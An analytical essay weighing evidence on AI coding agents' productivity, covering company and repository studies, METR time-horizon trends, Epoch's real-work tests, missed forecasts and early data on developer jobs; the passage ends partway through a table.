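Here *W* is the time to write the prompt, *I* the time to wait for the answer, and *C* the time to check it. *E* is the price of the attempt, converted into working time. *P* is the chance that the answer is good enough to finish the task, and *H* is the time the task would take by hand. If the result is above 1, the tool takes more working time, including *E*, than it saves.

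Suppose a prompt takes three minutes to write, the answer takes two minutes to arrive and ten to check, and the price is negligible. Half the answers are good enough, and the task would take 40 minutes by hand. The ratio is

(3 + 2 + 10) / (0.5 × 40) = 15 / 20 = 0.75,

so the tool pays. A programmer who keeps trying will need two attempts on average, or 30 minutes. If checking takes 20 minutes instead of ten, the ratio is 25/20 = 1.25 and the average rises to 50 minutes, which is worse than doing the task by hand. With the other numbers unchanged, the tool stops paying once checking takes more than 15 minutes.

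The dividing line is the same for a programmer who gives up after one failure, as a sensible one might, even though the rule seems to assume that people keep prompting until they succeed. With ten minutes of checking, trying once and doing the task by hand if that fails takes 15 + 0.5 × 40 = 35 minutes on average, still less than 40. With 20 minutes of checking, it takes 45.

The rule assumes that checking catches every bad answer, so it leaves out the work of repairing mistakes that checking misses. It also counts waiting as lost time. That was reasonable for a chatbot that answered in a minute, but someone who does other useful work while an agent runs for an hour hasn't lost an hour. For today's agents, *I* should include only the time the programmer loses.

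Lefkowitz's own example is more generous to AI. The task takes 45 minutes by hand, writing the prompt and checking the answer take five minutes each, and AI responds in one minute. The ratio is 0.49 if AI succeeds on every second attempt, and passes 1 only when AI needs five attempts. He thought this case was far too favourable, and assumed that *P* would start at 50% and go down. That assumption needs checking against current models, but the formula works for any value of *P*.

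He also expected people to misjudge the numbers that matter most. He thought they remember the prompt that saved four hours and forget the ten-minute failures before it, even if those added up to six hours. They will therefore underestimate *C* and overestimate *P*. *C* also includes a senior developer's time if a junior colleague believes a wrong answer and the senior developer has to fix the result.

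METR's first trial lends some support to this warning. The developers' estimate afterwards was equivalent to 80 minutes for a task that took 119, or about 1.5 times as long. If a programmer guessed the 0.75 above and was wrong by the same factor, the true ratio would be about 1.12, and the tool would be slowing the programmer down. Today's users may judge better, or they may err in the other direction, as the Copilot users did. The rule can't correct for errors in the estimates used to apply it.

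A programmer can measure most of them by timing *W*, *I* and *C* and counting successes for *P*. *H* is harder to measure because nobody redoes a task by hand once AI has finished it. Doing a random share of tasks without AI gives an average, but many developers in METR's second trial refused to do this. METR points out that such trials may become more expensive as tools improve, because the extra effort needed to do each task without AI grows. A developer who works by hand only on the tasks where AI helps least will underestimate *H* for the rest, and may conclude that a useful tool isn't worth using.

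## What company and repository data show

A company can compare what thousands of developers produce before and after they start using a tool. GitHub's 2022 trial, which promoters liked to quote, found that developers worked 55.8% faster with Copilot, but it covered only one small task. By 2026, researchers could follow developers in their ordinary work for months. Most of these researchers count pull requests, which are developers' proposals to add changes to a project's shared code. Merging a pull request means accepting it.

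### Microsoft's rollout of two coding agents

In early 2026 Microsoft let its engineers use two command-line coding agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and GitHub's Copilot CLI. In *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents*, Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva (2026) followed tens of thousands of engineers from January 5 to April 29. All three work for Microsoft, which owns GitHub, sells AI tools and encourages its staff to use them. They disclose this and say it may have shaped their questions and interpretation.

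Only some divisions and individuals had access to Claude Code, so the researchers used Copilot CLI to study who adopts such tools. Colleagues' use was the best predictor of adoption. If more than a quarter of the people under the same manager's manager had recently used Copilot CLI, an engineer's odds of trying it that week were 216% higher than if none had. This may be because engineers copy their colleagues or because similar engineers work together. Engineers who already used Copilot in their editors were more likely to try the new tool but less likely to keep using it. Engineers who opened at least two pull requests a week were more likely than inactive ones to try it and to keep using it.

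Adopters tended to be busier already, so comparing their output with everyone else's would exaggerate the tools' effect. Murphy-Hill and colleagues therefore took engineers who used either agent in the first week and forecast how many pull requests they would have merged without it. They fitted a statistical model to 461 days of earlier data to capture how these engineers' output moved with that of engineers who never used either agent. Suppose adopters had usually merged 1.5 times as many pull requests as non-users. If non-users merged 0.4 a day each in February, the model would predict 0.6 for adopters, and an actual figure of 0.75 would be 25% above the forecast.

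Over 115 days, adopters merged 24% more pull requests than the forecast, with a 95% interval of 14.5% to 33.7%. The gain was 29% in February and 20% in March and April, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Copilot had been in Microsoft engineers' editors for years, so the estimate covers only the gain from adding command-line agents.

The researchers also ran the method with a false start date in October 2025 and found no effect. That is reassuring, but it can't rule out that some engineers started using the agents in January because they were beginning a project with a lot of coding. The choice of non-users may also exaggerate the gain. An engineer who moved to other duties in February would merge less and have little reason to try a coding agent, so they would stay among the non-users and lower the forecast.

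A second analysis compared different weeks for the same engineer. Engineers merged 15% more in weeks when they used an agent on three days than in weeks when they didn't use one, and 50% more when they used it on five or more days. This comparison controls for lasting differences between engineers, but not for how much they worked each week. Someone who uses an agent on five days has usually also coded on five days, and someone on holiday neither uses the agent nor merges anything. The researchers treat the result as an association.

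In the same kind of comparison, Copilot CLI users gained 25% and Claude Code users 11%. The result favors Microsoft, which owns GitHub, but it doesn't show that Copilot CLI is the better tool. The researchers suggest that engineers may have used the two tools for different tasks, or that Microsoft may have adapted Copilot CLI to the way its engineers work.

The count of merged pull requests also ignores their size. If the average pull request became 20% smaller, a 24% increase in their number would leave the total amount of change about the same (1.24 × 0.8 = 0.99). The researchers didn't measure whether this happened, how long colleagues spent reviewing the extra pull requests, or how many faults those contained. They also didn't count the bill for the AI, which they say can run into millions of dollars a year at a large company. The 24% is good evidence that keen early users produced more,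 but it doesn't yet demonstrate a benefit.

### Do higher benchmark scores mean more finished work?

AI companies usually advertise a new model with its scores on coding benchmarks. One of these, SWE-Bench Pro, gives a model problems that developers have already solved in real projects, and counts an answer as right if it passes the tests from the original fix. Claude Fable 5 scored 80.0% and Claude Opus 4.8 69.2%. Hua (2026), in *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done*, studied whether developers finish more work with the higher-scoring model.

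A US export control directive made this possible. On June 12, 2026, three days after Fable 5's release, it cut off every customer's access for 19 days, and most users switched to Opus 4.8. Hua followed 297 developers who had used Fable 5 in those three days, and compared them with 8,908 who used Opus 4.8 and never Fable 5. The data came from public pull requests on GitHub whose descriptions named the model. The main outcome was the merge rate, the share of pull requests merged within seven days. Hua estimated

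*Y* = *α* + *γ* + *β*₀*P*₀ + *β*₁*P*₁ + *β*₃*P*₃ + *ε*,

where *Y* is 1 if a pull request merged in time and 0 otherwise. Each developer has a separate constant *α*, so the model compares the same person's work with and without Fable 5. Each day has a constant *γ*, which removes anything that affected everyone, such as a public holiday. For Fable 5 users, *P*₀, *P*₁ and *P*₃ mark the periods before the release, before the suspension and after it. The suspension itself is the baseline, so the average of *β*₁ and *β*₃ is the effect of having access.

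On seven Wednesdays in July and August, 91.7% of the pull requests that named Opus 4.8 merged in time, compared with 89.2% of those that named Fable 5. When Hua compared only pull requests by the same developer in the same project, the gap fell from 2.6 percentage points to 0.9, which could easily be chance. Opus 4.8, the lower-scoring model, had looked better largely because different people were using the two models.

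| Comparison | Change with the higher-scoring model | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Merge rate with access to Fable 5 | +1.4 points | −1.4 to +4.3 |
| Merge rate after five other upgrades | −0.9 points | −1.9 to +0.2 |
| Pull requests merged per week after six upgrades | +2.4% | −4.9% to +10.2% |

The upgrade figures compare the week before developers switched models with the week after. None of the three results is statistically significant.

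The upgrade data could still fail to show a real effect. About 95% of pull requests merged in time even before the upgrades, so the merge rate could rise by five points at most. The data do make it unlikely that better models halved the number left unmerged, since that would have added about 2.5 points. But in a sample of 2,019 pull requests, developers had merged 95% themselves, and 90% had no approval from anybody else, so a merge mainly shows that the developer was satisfied. If Fable 5 wrote cleaner code, the merge rate probably wouldn't show it.

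The merge rate also doesn't measure time saved. Suppose a developer spends three hours prompting and making repairs to finish a pull request with one model, but one hour with a better one. Both pull requests merge, so the rate stays the same. The weekly count would rise only if the developer used the two spare hours for more pull requests, and the data are consistent with a rise of up to 10%. METR's pilot on a single task found that Fable 5 saved a lot of time compared with an older model.

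The data on Fable 5 are also limited. Only about 1% of merged Claude Code pull requests name the model in their description, and after the suspension 27% of the group's pull requests named Fable 5. Hua's title is therefore too strong. The study found no sign that people got more work merged, but it didn't measure how much effort that work took. The study is better evidence against dramatic claims, because an upgrade that immediately doubled people's output would have shown up clearly in the weekly count.

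Hua suggests that the older model can already do the tasks developers give to agents. Suppose a developer hands over 50 routine tasks a month and keeps ten hard ones. If both models can do all 50 and the new one could also do six of the hard ones, the developer would benefit from the upgrade only by handing over harder work. Pull request descriptions gave no sign that people did this in the first week, but a week is a short time to learn what a new model can do. A higher score is a good reason to try a model on harder tasks, but it doesn't measure how much time the model will save on the tasks people already give it.

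None of this contradicts the Microsoft result, which compared using agents with not using them, whereas Hua compared one good model with another.

### What developers hand over and what they keep

Huang, Reyna and colleagues (2025), in *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control*, watched 13 developers work with agents and surveyed another 99 between August and October 2025. All had at least three years' professional experience. The researchers counted how many survey respondents described each kind of task as suitable or unsuitable for agents:

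| Task | Suitable | Unsuitable |
|---|---|---|
| Small or simple tasks | 33 | 1 |
| Following a well-defined plan | 28 | 2 |
| Repetitive work | 26 | 0 |
| Writing tests | 19 | 2 |
| Debugging in general | 12 | 8 |
| High-level planning and design | 13 | 23 |
| Working with existing or old code | 3 | 17 |
| Complex tasks | 3 | 16 |
| Business rules and specialist knowledge | 2 | 15 |
| Replacing human decisions | 0 | 12 |

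These are opinions, not success rates. The researchers recruited people who had shown an interest in AI projects on GitHub, and 6% of those they emailed responded. The sample probably leans towards enthusiasts, which makes the lower half of the table more striking. The opinions are also about the agents of 2025. One observed developer had already moved a program to the web library React in three days instead of the expected two weeks, and agents have since ported programs as large as Bun. Some of the "unsuitable" verdicts are probably out of date, though those about human decisions may last longer.

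The developers kept close control. Two wrote plans of about 70 steps with an agent's help but never let it carry out more than six steps at once. The nine who used agents to change code in their own field reviewed every change. Three working outside their field let the agent lead the coding and didn't necessarily read the result, although they watched its decisions and tested what the program did.

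### Code in unfamiliar languages

Those three developers illustrate a kind of transfer that sceptics have reason to doubt. An agent may help a Python programmer write Python because the programmer can spot its mistakes, but it might help the same programmer much less with Rust. In *Agentic Delegation and the Language Frontier of Software Developers*, Quispe and Xu (2026) looked at whether people start producing code in new languages when they adopt Claude Code. Xu works at GitHub, and Quispe worked there during the research, although Claude Code competes with GitHub's own agent.

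One study reconstructed the public work of 5,346 developers over 28 months, covering 57 million changed files. It dated adoption by the first commit that listed Claude as a co-author, and compared early adopters with later ones. In the month of adoption, developers worked in 2.5 more languages than expected; their earlier average was 0.9.

Much of that jump would be expected in any month when a developer published code. The 0.9 average includes months with no published code. In the months before adoption when developers did publish code, they used 2.9 languages on average. The adoption month includes a public commit by definition, so even an ordinary active month would show a rise of about two languages.

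The number of new languages is more relevant, though it has a milder form of the same problem. Developers began about 1.2 more languages than expected that month. A language counted as new if the developer hadn't used it publicly since January 2024. The increase was still 0.8 when Quispe and Xu excluded the languages in the first Claude commit, and 0.7 when they counted only commits that didn't credit Claude. By two months after adoption, developers were starting new languages at their usual rate again. The number of languages they used each month stayed higher for longer, but that increase faded too.

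Claude Code may not have caused all of this, because people choose when to adopt it. Someone who has already decided to write a Rust program may install Claude Code to help write it. Linus Torvalds did something similar when he let an agent write a Python visualizer for his guitar-pedal project. The agent still helps such people, since some would otherwise have given up or taken far longer, but the data can't show how many.

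Quispe and Xu note that they measured which languages people publish code in, not which ones they know. Their results suggest that agents are still useful enough outside developers' usual languages for them to publish the code. The study didn't test whether that code was any good, and the developers who published it may not be able to judge it well.

### Speed and complexity in open-source projects

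Agarwal, He and Vasilescu (2026), in *AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?*, did look at quality. They followed open-source projects month by month before and after each project's first pull request from an agent, usually in mid-2025. They separated 401 projects with no earlier trace of AI from 117 that had already used AI editors such as Cursor, and matched both groups with similar projects that hadn't adopted agents.

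| Average change after adoption | No earlier AI tools | AI editors first |
|---|---|---|
| Commits per month | +36% | +3% |
| Lines added per month | +77% | −6% |
| Warnings from code-checking software | +18% | +19% |
| Complexity score | +35% | +43% |

In projects new to AI, commits more than doubled in the first month and then settled at a smaller gain. In projects that had already used AI editors, commits rose by 16% to 28% for about three months, but by the sixth month they were 35% below the expected level. The complexity score, which rises when code becomes harder for people to follow, for example because of many nested conditions, stayed high in both groups.

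The increases in complexity are worrying because they suggest that fast work now may make projects harder to maintain later. But the group with AI editors is small, and its rise in warnings isn't statistically significant. Its complexity was also already high two months before the first agent pull request, so agents can't be the whole cause. The gains in speed may also be overstated, because the researchers included only projects with at least ten agent pull requests, which leaves out those that tried an agent and gave up.

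Microsoft's engineers had also used AI in their editors first, yet their gain lasted for the four months studied. Murphy-Hill and colleagues noticed a similar conflict with an earlier study of Cursor, in which the gains vanished by the third month. They suggest that the newer agents are better, and that following the same people produces different results from following whole projects. Both could also help explain the difference here. The Microsoft study has no data on complexity, so its engineers may have been building up the same problem undetected.

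### From code written to value for users

Suppose a shop's programmers use an agent to add gift vouchers to its website. A company could measure the result at four stages, and each could look good while the next does not:

| Measure | In the example | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Lines written | The agent writes 900 lines | 300 would have been enough |
| Changes merged | The team merges three pull requests | It used to submit the same work as one |
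| Software delivered | The voucher page goes live | It waits three weeks for testing, or fails and has to come down |
| Value to users | Customers buy vouchers | Hardly anybody wants one |

Software delivery has improved more slowly than coding. In a survey by GitLab, which makes software for managing and releasing code, 78% of respondents said they code faster. InfoQ's *AI Tools Accelerates Coding, But Not Overall Software Delivery, GitLab Research Finds* (2026) reports that delivery hadn't sped up because testing and review held it back. This is roughly what one would expect if coding takes only 30% of the week.

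CircleCI has records of how its customers build and test software. Early in the year, its report *The new reality of software delivery* (2026) reported that teams were writing far more code but getting fewer changes into production. By August much of the disruption had eased. *Your AI software factory has an inventory problem*, in the company's newsletter, Confident Commit (2026), said that the success rate of builds on the main version of a program had recovered from a five-year low. But most teams still weren't shipping faster, and activity on unfinished work had grown by 40% since the first quarter. The recovery suggests that some of the early trouble was temporary. CircleCI does, however, profit if companies decide that testing is their bottleneck.

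Google's DORA programme studies how quickly teams deliver software and how often their releases cause problems. The *DORA 2025 State of AI-assisted Software Development Report* by DeBellis, Storer and colleagues (2025) draws on a survey of nearly 5,000 technology professionals. TechTarget reports that the survey no longer linked AI use with slower delivery but still linked it with less stable software. Harvey (2025), in *DORA 2025*, summarises the result as better throughput, often with a loss of stability. He told TechTarget that this was no surprise, because companies always feel pressure to move faster first. A survey like this can't show that AI caused the instability. DORA's May 2026 report, a guide to calculating the return on AI spending, warns of a dip in productivity in the first one to three months, according to DevOps Paradox's *What the DORA AI ROI Report Really Says* (2026).

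Speed and stability have to be judged together. If a team releases 100 changes a month and 5% cause failures, it has five failures to repair. If AI helps it release 124 and 8% cause failures, it has about ten. Whether the team is better off depends on how much the extra changes are worth and how bad the failures are. Some companies are trying to keep failures from rising. InfoQ's *Spotify More Than Doubled Monthly Code Changes as AI Accelerated Development* (2026) describes how Spotify reviewed its testing, monitoring and ability to undo bad releases after the number of merged changes more than doubled.

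Nielsen (2026), in *Ten takeaways from the AI Engineering Report 2026*, makes the more basic objection that companies report finishing their backlogs faster without showing that this helps anybody outside the company. None of the five studies measured value to users either. People can often measure the value of a single improvement, though. For example, the hosting company Prisma measured how much less memory a leaking script used after Bun's port to Rust.

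Measuring the value of the extra work is harder, because a team usually does its most important work first, with or without AI. Suppose a team used to merge 100 changes a month and now merges 124. If the extra 24 are worth half as much on average as the other 100, the total value rises by 12%, before accounting for the cost of the AI and the time spent on reviews and repairs.

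## Forecasts that programmers will be obsolete

Some people who expect programmers to become obsolete have given dates, so their forecasts can be checked. The best-known example comes from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who spoke in Washington on March 10, 2025. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' transcript, *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic* (2025), he described a world "where AI is writing 90 percent of the code" and said, "I think we'll be there in three to six months." He added that in 12 months "we may be in a world" where AI writes "essentially all of the code".

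The first deadline therefore fell between June 10 and September 10, 2025, and the second on March 10, 2026. The word "may" makes the second forecast much weaker.

Amodei expected that on both dates programmers would still be needed to specify what a program should do, make the main design decisions, fit the code to other people's code, and judge whether the design was secure. He expected them to become more productive while AI was bad at these things. But he thought that AI would eventually take over "all those little islands" too, in programming and in every other industry. He gave no date for that, though earlier in the evening he had said, with 70 or 80 per cent confidence, that models able to do any remote work were two to four years away. That means between March 2027 and March 2029, so his forecast of obsolescence isn't due yet.

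Fortune (2025) wrote that his prediction "could kill thousands of jobs in software development", although the article also mentioned the work he thought programmers would still do.

### What happened by the deadlines

Nobody has measured how much of the world's code AI writes, as EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026) points out. The available figures cover one company and one survey:

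| Whose code | Period | AI's share |
|---|---|---|
| 1,149 technology professionals, by their own estimate | 2025 | 42% |
| Google's new code | Autumn 2025 | 50% |
| Google's new code | April 2026 | 75% |

The 42% comes from Sonar, a company that makes code-checking software, and it includes code that AI "significantly assisted", so the share that AI wrote was probably lower. If Amodei meant code in general, he missed the first deadline by a wide margin. In October 2025 he said the forecast had already come true inside Anthropic and at some of its customers. That makes the forecast correct only if "the code" meant code produced by the most enthusiastic users of AI, and few listeners would have understood it that way. He missed the second deadline at Google too, where people were still writing a quarter of the new code a month after it passed.

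In a later interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Amodei said the technology had advanced about as he expected, give or take "a year or two". That margin is reasonable for a forecast about a decade but far too wide for one about three to six months, because almost any miss would fall within it.

Amodei missed his deadline but was right about the direction. AI now writes most of the code at the leading AI companies, and some programmers elsewhere, such as Jason McCreary, barely look at code any more. A sceptic who took the missed deadline as proof that AI would never write most code would have been more wrong than he was.

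### Writing the code and needing a programmer

Suppose a team writes 1,000 lines of code a week by hand. It starts using agents, keeps writing its 1,000 lines, and adds 9,000 lines of AI-written tests and dashboards. AI now writes 90% of the team's code, but the programmers write as much as before. A second team also wrote 1,000 lines a week by hand, and agents now write 900 of them. AI's share is again 90%, but the programmers write only a tenth as much as before. The same percentage can describe either team, which is a good reason to share Linus Torvalds's irritation at boasts of "99%".

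Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that AI was writing most of Google's production code, but that about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer the work or contribute to it (Decrypt, *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*, 2026). DeepMind also found no significant speed-up in its own AI progress. Its newest model, Gemini 4 Argon, had scored above the trend, but the lab credited this to more computing power and organisational investment.

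The 88% is good evidence that a company can let AI write most of its code and still need programmers, but it doesn't show how many. Suppose that 100 changes used to take four hours of human work each, or 400 hours in all. If 12 of them now need no human work and the other 88 need an hour each, the total falls to 88 hours. The company would still need a person for most changes, but the work would take 78% less time.

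DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, sounded more enthusiastic a month later. He called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). He meant AI that helps scientists design, train and debug its successors. This is hard to reconcile with October's finding, unless AI is helping a great deal with work that would otherwise have slowed down, or a lot changed within a few weeks. The October report has the advantage of being based on a measurement. Even in Kavukcuoglu's account, AI assists scientists and hasn't replaced them.

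### Ewerlöf's case that coding isn't solved

Ewerlöf grants that AI has made code much cheaper to create, but says most of the cost of software comes later, from keeping it reliable and secure as more people use it. He also doubts that AI can yet be trusted to make a program do what it is supposed to do, and suspects that people who don't read AI's code are the most confident in it.

In his view, how closely someone should read code depends on how much harm a mistake could do. This depends on how many people use the program, whether one failure would set off others, what would contain the damage, and how soon anyone would notice. He exempts personal software, proofs of concept, software deployed to cause harm, and throwaway automation with easily checked results, such as a script that processes images. But he thinks most software that companies pay engineers to build is in fields such as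 health care, finance and aviation, where mistakes can lose money or kill people.

His most important argument is that a person has to answer for what an AI does, because nobody can fine or imprison the AI. "You cannot be responsible for what you don't understand," he writes, so somebody has to understand the code.

The first step is sound, but the second is too strong. Torvalds answers for the whole Linux kernel, yet he can't understand every change in detail. He relies on maintainers who know their own parts, on tests, and on being able to undo a bad change. If agents proved as dependable as those maintainers, someone could rely on them in the same way. Accountability also doesn't require any particular number of programmers. A law requiring a named engineer for every medical program would protect one job per program, even where ten people do the work today.

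Ewerlöf's point about the work that comes after code is written is a good answer to anyone who counts only the time spent writing it. But AI can do some of that later work too. It already finds security flaws in curl and helps fix bugs in the Linux kernel, and Torvalds wanted it for maintenance before he wanted it for writing code.

Ewerlöf's biggest mistake is to call coding one of the last areas that the current generation of LLMs will take over. He reasons that code has to be logically correct, whereas a report or a social media post can be convincing without being correct. But he acknowledges that agents use compilers and tests to correct themselves. AI companies use similar checks in reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of reporting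 by MIT Technology Review, credits this training for much of the progress in coding and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers. The strict logic of code is therefore a large part of why AI learned to program so early.

### Can testing replace reading?

The most serious reply to Ewerlöf is that agents can test software more thoroughly than people can read it. Salvatore Sanfilippo makes a similar case for testing. Suppose a fault appears for one input in a million. A tired reader could easily miss it. If an agent writes a test that tries ten million random inputs, the chance of missing the fault is

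(1 − 1/1,000,000)^10,000,000 ≈ e^−10,

or about one in 22,000.

Random tests are bad at finding very rare faults. If a program fails for only one of the 18 billion billion possible 64-bit numbers, ten million random tries will almost certainly miss it, but a person reading the code might notice the unusual line that handles that number. An agent can also read the code and then choose inputs that exercise that line, so people's advantage here is shrinking.

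A test also needs a right answer to compare the result with. Suppose a hospital program is specified to calculate doses from a patient's weight in pounds, but the nurses enter kilograms. An agent could run any number of tests against the specification, and the program would pass them all. Somebody who knows the ward could spot the mistake by reading the specification or watching a nurse use the program, without looking at the code.

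Better testing could therefore let people skip reading most code, including some code in the fields Ewerlöf considers risky. Somebody would still have to decide what the program should do, which Fred Brooks considered the hard part. But that person might not be a programmer, since a pharmacist, for example, knows more about doses.

### How METR measures time horizons

Arguments like these can go on forever without measurements. METR has tried to measure how much work a model can do by itself. It gives models a large set of tasks, mostly in software, and rates the difficulty of each by how long skilled people need for it. It then fits a curve showing how a model's chance of success falls as tasks get longer. In a simplified form, the odds of success on a task of length *t* are

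(*h*/*t*)^*k*,

where *h* is the model's time horizon and *k* controls how steeply success falls. When *t* equals *h* the odds are one to one, which is the 50% in the definition of a time horizon.

In March 2025 the longest horizon was about an hour. On November 20, 2026, Kinniment and colleagues reported that public models have horizons of up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks with checkable answers, and that horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months.

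Completing half of the tasks is a low standard for many kinds of work. If *k* were 1, a model with a 27-hour horizon would succeed 80% of the time on tasks of 27/4 hours, or just under seven hours, and 99% of the time on tasks of 27/99 hours, or about 16 minutes. A user can run the agent again if a test catches the failure at once, but even 99% may be too low when a failure goes unnoticed for months.

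The human times are also less certain than the chart suggests. In an earlier version of the test, METR (2026) had timed people on only five of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, and used estimates for the rest. It also found that the trend depended somewhat on which tasks it included. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, recalculated the results to allow for uncertain human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every recalculation, but a consistent error in the human times could make the horizons too long or too short by a factor of 2.3. Counting people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. ErnestScribbler couldn't test whether METR had used more skilled people on the harder tasks, which could also change the doubling time.

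A tenfold increase in the time horizon doesn't always represent the same amount of progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that two-minute tasks are hardly easier for AI than 30-minute tasks. Going from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, which makes some of the earlier growth less impressive than it looked. Above 30 minutes, though, difficulty rises fairly steadily with the logarithm of task length, and all the growth since March 2025 is in that range.

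### A year at the same pace

If horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months, then in a year they will reach

27 × 2^(12/3.6) ≈ 27 × 10 = 270 hours,

or about seven working weeks of 40 hours. The table shows how much this depends on the assumptions.

| Assumption | Horizon after a year | Working weeks |
|---|---|---|
| 27 hours now, doubling every 3.6 months | 270 hours | 7 |
| 27 hours now, doubling every seven months, as METR found for 2019 to 2025 | 89 hours | 2 |
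| True horizon now 2.3 times shorter, doubling every 3.6 months | 118 hours | 3 |
| True horizon now 2.3 times longer, doubling every 3.6 months | 626 hours | 16 |

People who share METR's chart often imply that AI will soon replace a large proportion of knowledge workers, as Transformer's *Against the METR graph* observes. The projection supports a narrower claim, that by late 2027 models would complete about half of the checkable tasks that take a skilled person seven weeks. That would still be an enormous change. But few programmers spend seven weeks working from a complete specification to produce something a computer can mark, and they usually learn partway through that the customer wanted something else.

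On the other hand, people who direct agents can already get far more done than the horizon suggests, because it is measured on models working alone. Jarred Sumner, an expert directing dozens of agents, ported Bun in 11 days, though that result isn't typical.

This projection deserves to be taken more seriously than a promoter's video, partly because METR counts failures as well as successes, and partly because a measured trend makes predictions that can turn out to be wrong. A task length of one hour in March 2025, doubling every seven months, would have reached about seven hours by November 2026. The measured figure was 27 hours, though on different tasks. The trend's prediction was too low, and someone who had dismissed it as hype and expected no growth would have been even further off.

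It can still be hard to tell in the middle of a trend whether it has changed. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who has since joined METR, predicted that the longest time horizon at the end of the year would be 24 hours, with a 60% chance that it would be between 15 and 40 hours. The best model at the time had a horizon of about five hours. Within weeks METR put Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, and in March Cotra (2026) wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that her forecast already felt much too conservative. By November the longest horizon was 27 hours, close to her original forecast. METR had changed its tasks in the meantime, so the match could be partly luck. But the 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, so the 12-hour estimate was weak evidence for abandoning a forecast.

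### Real work at Epoch AI

*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes how Epoch AI tests models on its own employees' work, including graphic design and planning research projects. The models have to gather context and use tools, and Epoch judges the results by the standard it expects of its staff. An Epoch researcher who tried an early version of this in February found that AI failed every task taken from his job. He forecast that this would no longer be true by the end of the decade.

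By October the leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, were averaging 65% of the marks. In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models, including newer versions of both. None met the employee standard on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two are roughly level on Epoch's index of benchmarks.

Two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analysing a data centre, but in research tasks the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people, so it is doubtful that a model could find these faults by checking its own work.

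Epoch's result is compatible with METR's 27-hour horizon partly because the two groups grade work differently. METR's figure describes tasks with checkable answers and requires a model to succeed half the time. Under Epoch's grading, work can earn most of the marks and still not be good enough to use. Suppose a report has to meet ten requirements, and a model has an independent 82% chance of meeting each one. It will meet all ten only about 14% of the time (0.82^10). Someone could still save a lot of time by starting from the model's draft.

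The kind of work differs too. METR found a similar gap on tasks that are hard to check. When it asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff considered none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. They are improving at this kind of work. A year ago they were clearly below the bar at designing tests, and newer ones such as Claude Opus 5.5 are "borderline above the bar". But Matt Putz of METR expects that trends on hard-to-check tasks will remain difficult to establish.

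Epoch's tasks come from a research organisation, so they are weaker evidence about programming than about office work in general. Data on AI companies' own work are more relevant. OpenAI reported in November that its models did worse on real tasks from its employees than on the easier-to-check tasks in METR's original set. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compares such data from OpenAI and Google with projections of METR's trend. He finds that, at an 80% success rate, the projected horizons are 33 times as long as the one OpenAI observed in its own work and 41 times as long as Google's.

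These ratios compare different things. Naam's projections are reconstructed from benchmark scores, while the companies' figures come from tasks that employees chose to give AI, and employees may give it harder or vaguer tasks as it improves. Even if the factor of 33 is right, it means a delay of only about five doublings, or 18 months at the current pace, if both horizons grow equally fast. Naam argues that they don't, and that OpenAI's real-work horizon grew much more slowly than the projections from June to October. Slower growth would be a much better reason to doubt the forecasts than the size of the gap, but four months is a short time to measure a growth rate.

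### Who forecast badly

Sceptics have often been more wrong than the people they criticise. In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), the writer Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of AI forecasts. The public underestimated progress the most, along with superforecasters, who have excellent records at predicting world events. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. Company leaders slightly overestimated it, which fits Amodei's missed deadlines.

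Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but by Todd's count the companies reached $100 billion by July. Todd was more bullish than most, but his own forecast for FrontierMath, a test of difficult mathematics, was also far too low. He predicted a best score of 32% by the end of 2026, and models reached 94% by September.

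Sceptics who expected slow progress should take this seriously. Company leaders did exaggerate, so distrusting them was reasonable, but the supposedly neutral forecasters made larger errors. Many sceptical programmers gave no numbers, so Todd's method can't score them. They ask enthusiasts to say what would count as failure, so they should also name a task they expect AI to be unable to do by a certain date.

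Neither revenue nor a mathematics score measures demonstrated benefit, however. In May 2026 some companies were ranking engineers by how much AI they used, a practice known as "tokenmaxxing", according to *AI is reshaping software engineering, here's what developers say* (The News International, 2026), a summary of a Business Insider investigation. By the end of that month Uber's chief operating officer was calling the rising bills unacceptable, and Amazon had scrapped its internal leaderboard. Some of the revenue that beat the forecasts evidently came from use that customers decided wasn't worth the money.

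### Jobs and vacancies

In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025) looked for AI's effects on employment in records from ADP, a large US payroll company. By July 2025, the number of software developers aged 22 to 25 had fallen by nearly 20% from its peak in late 2022, while older developers had kept their jobs. Software vacancies on the job site Indeed fell even more steeply. They more than doubled between early 2020 and 2022, then dropped to about 35% below their early-2020 level by early 2025.

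Both declines came before the agents of 2026, and most of the fall in vacancies came before Claude Code existed. Agents therefore can't have caused most of it. There are several other explanations, and more than one could be true:

| Explanation | Evidence for it | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| AI does work that companies used to give to juniors | Young developers lost the most jobs | Junior hiring falls as much at companies that hardly use AI |
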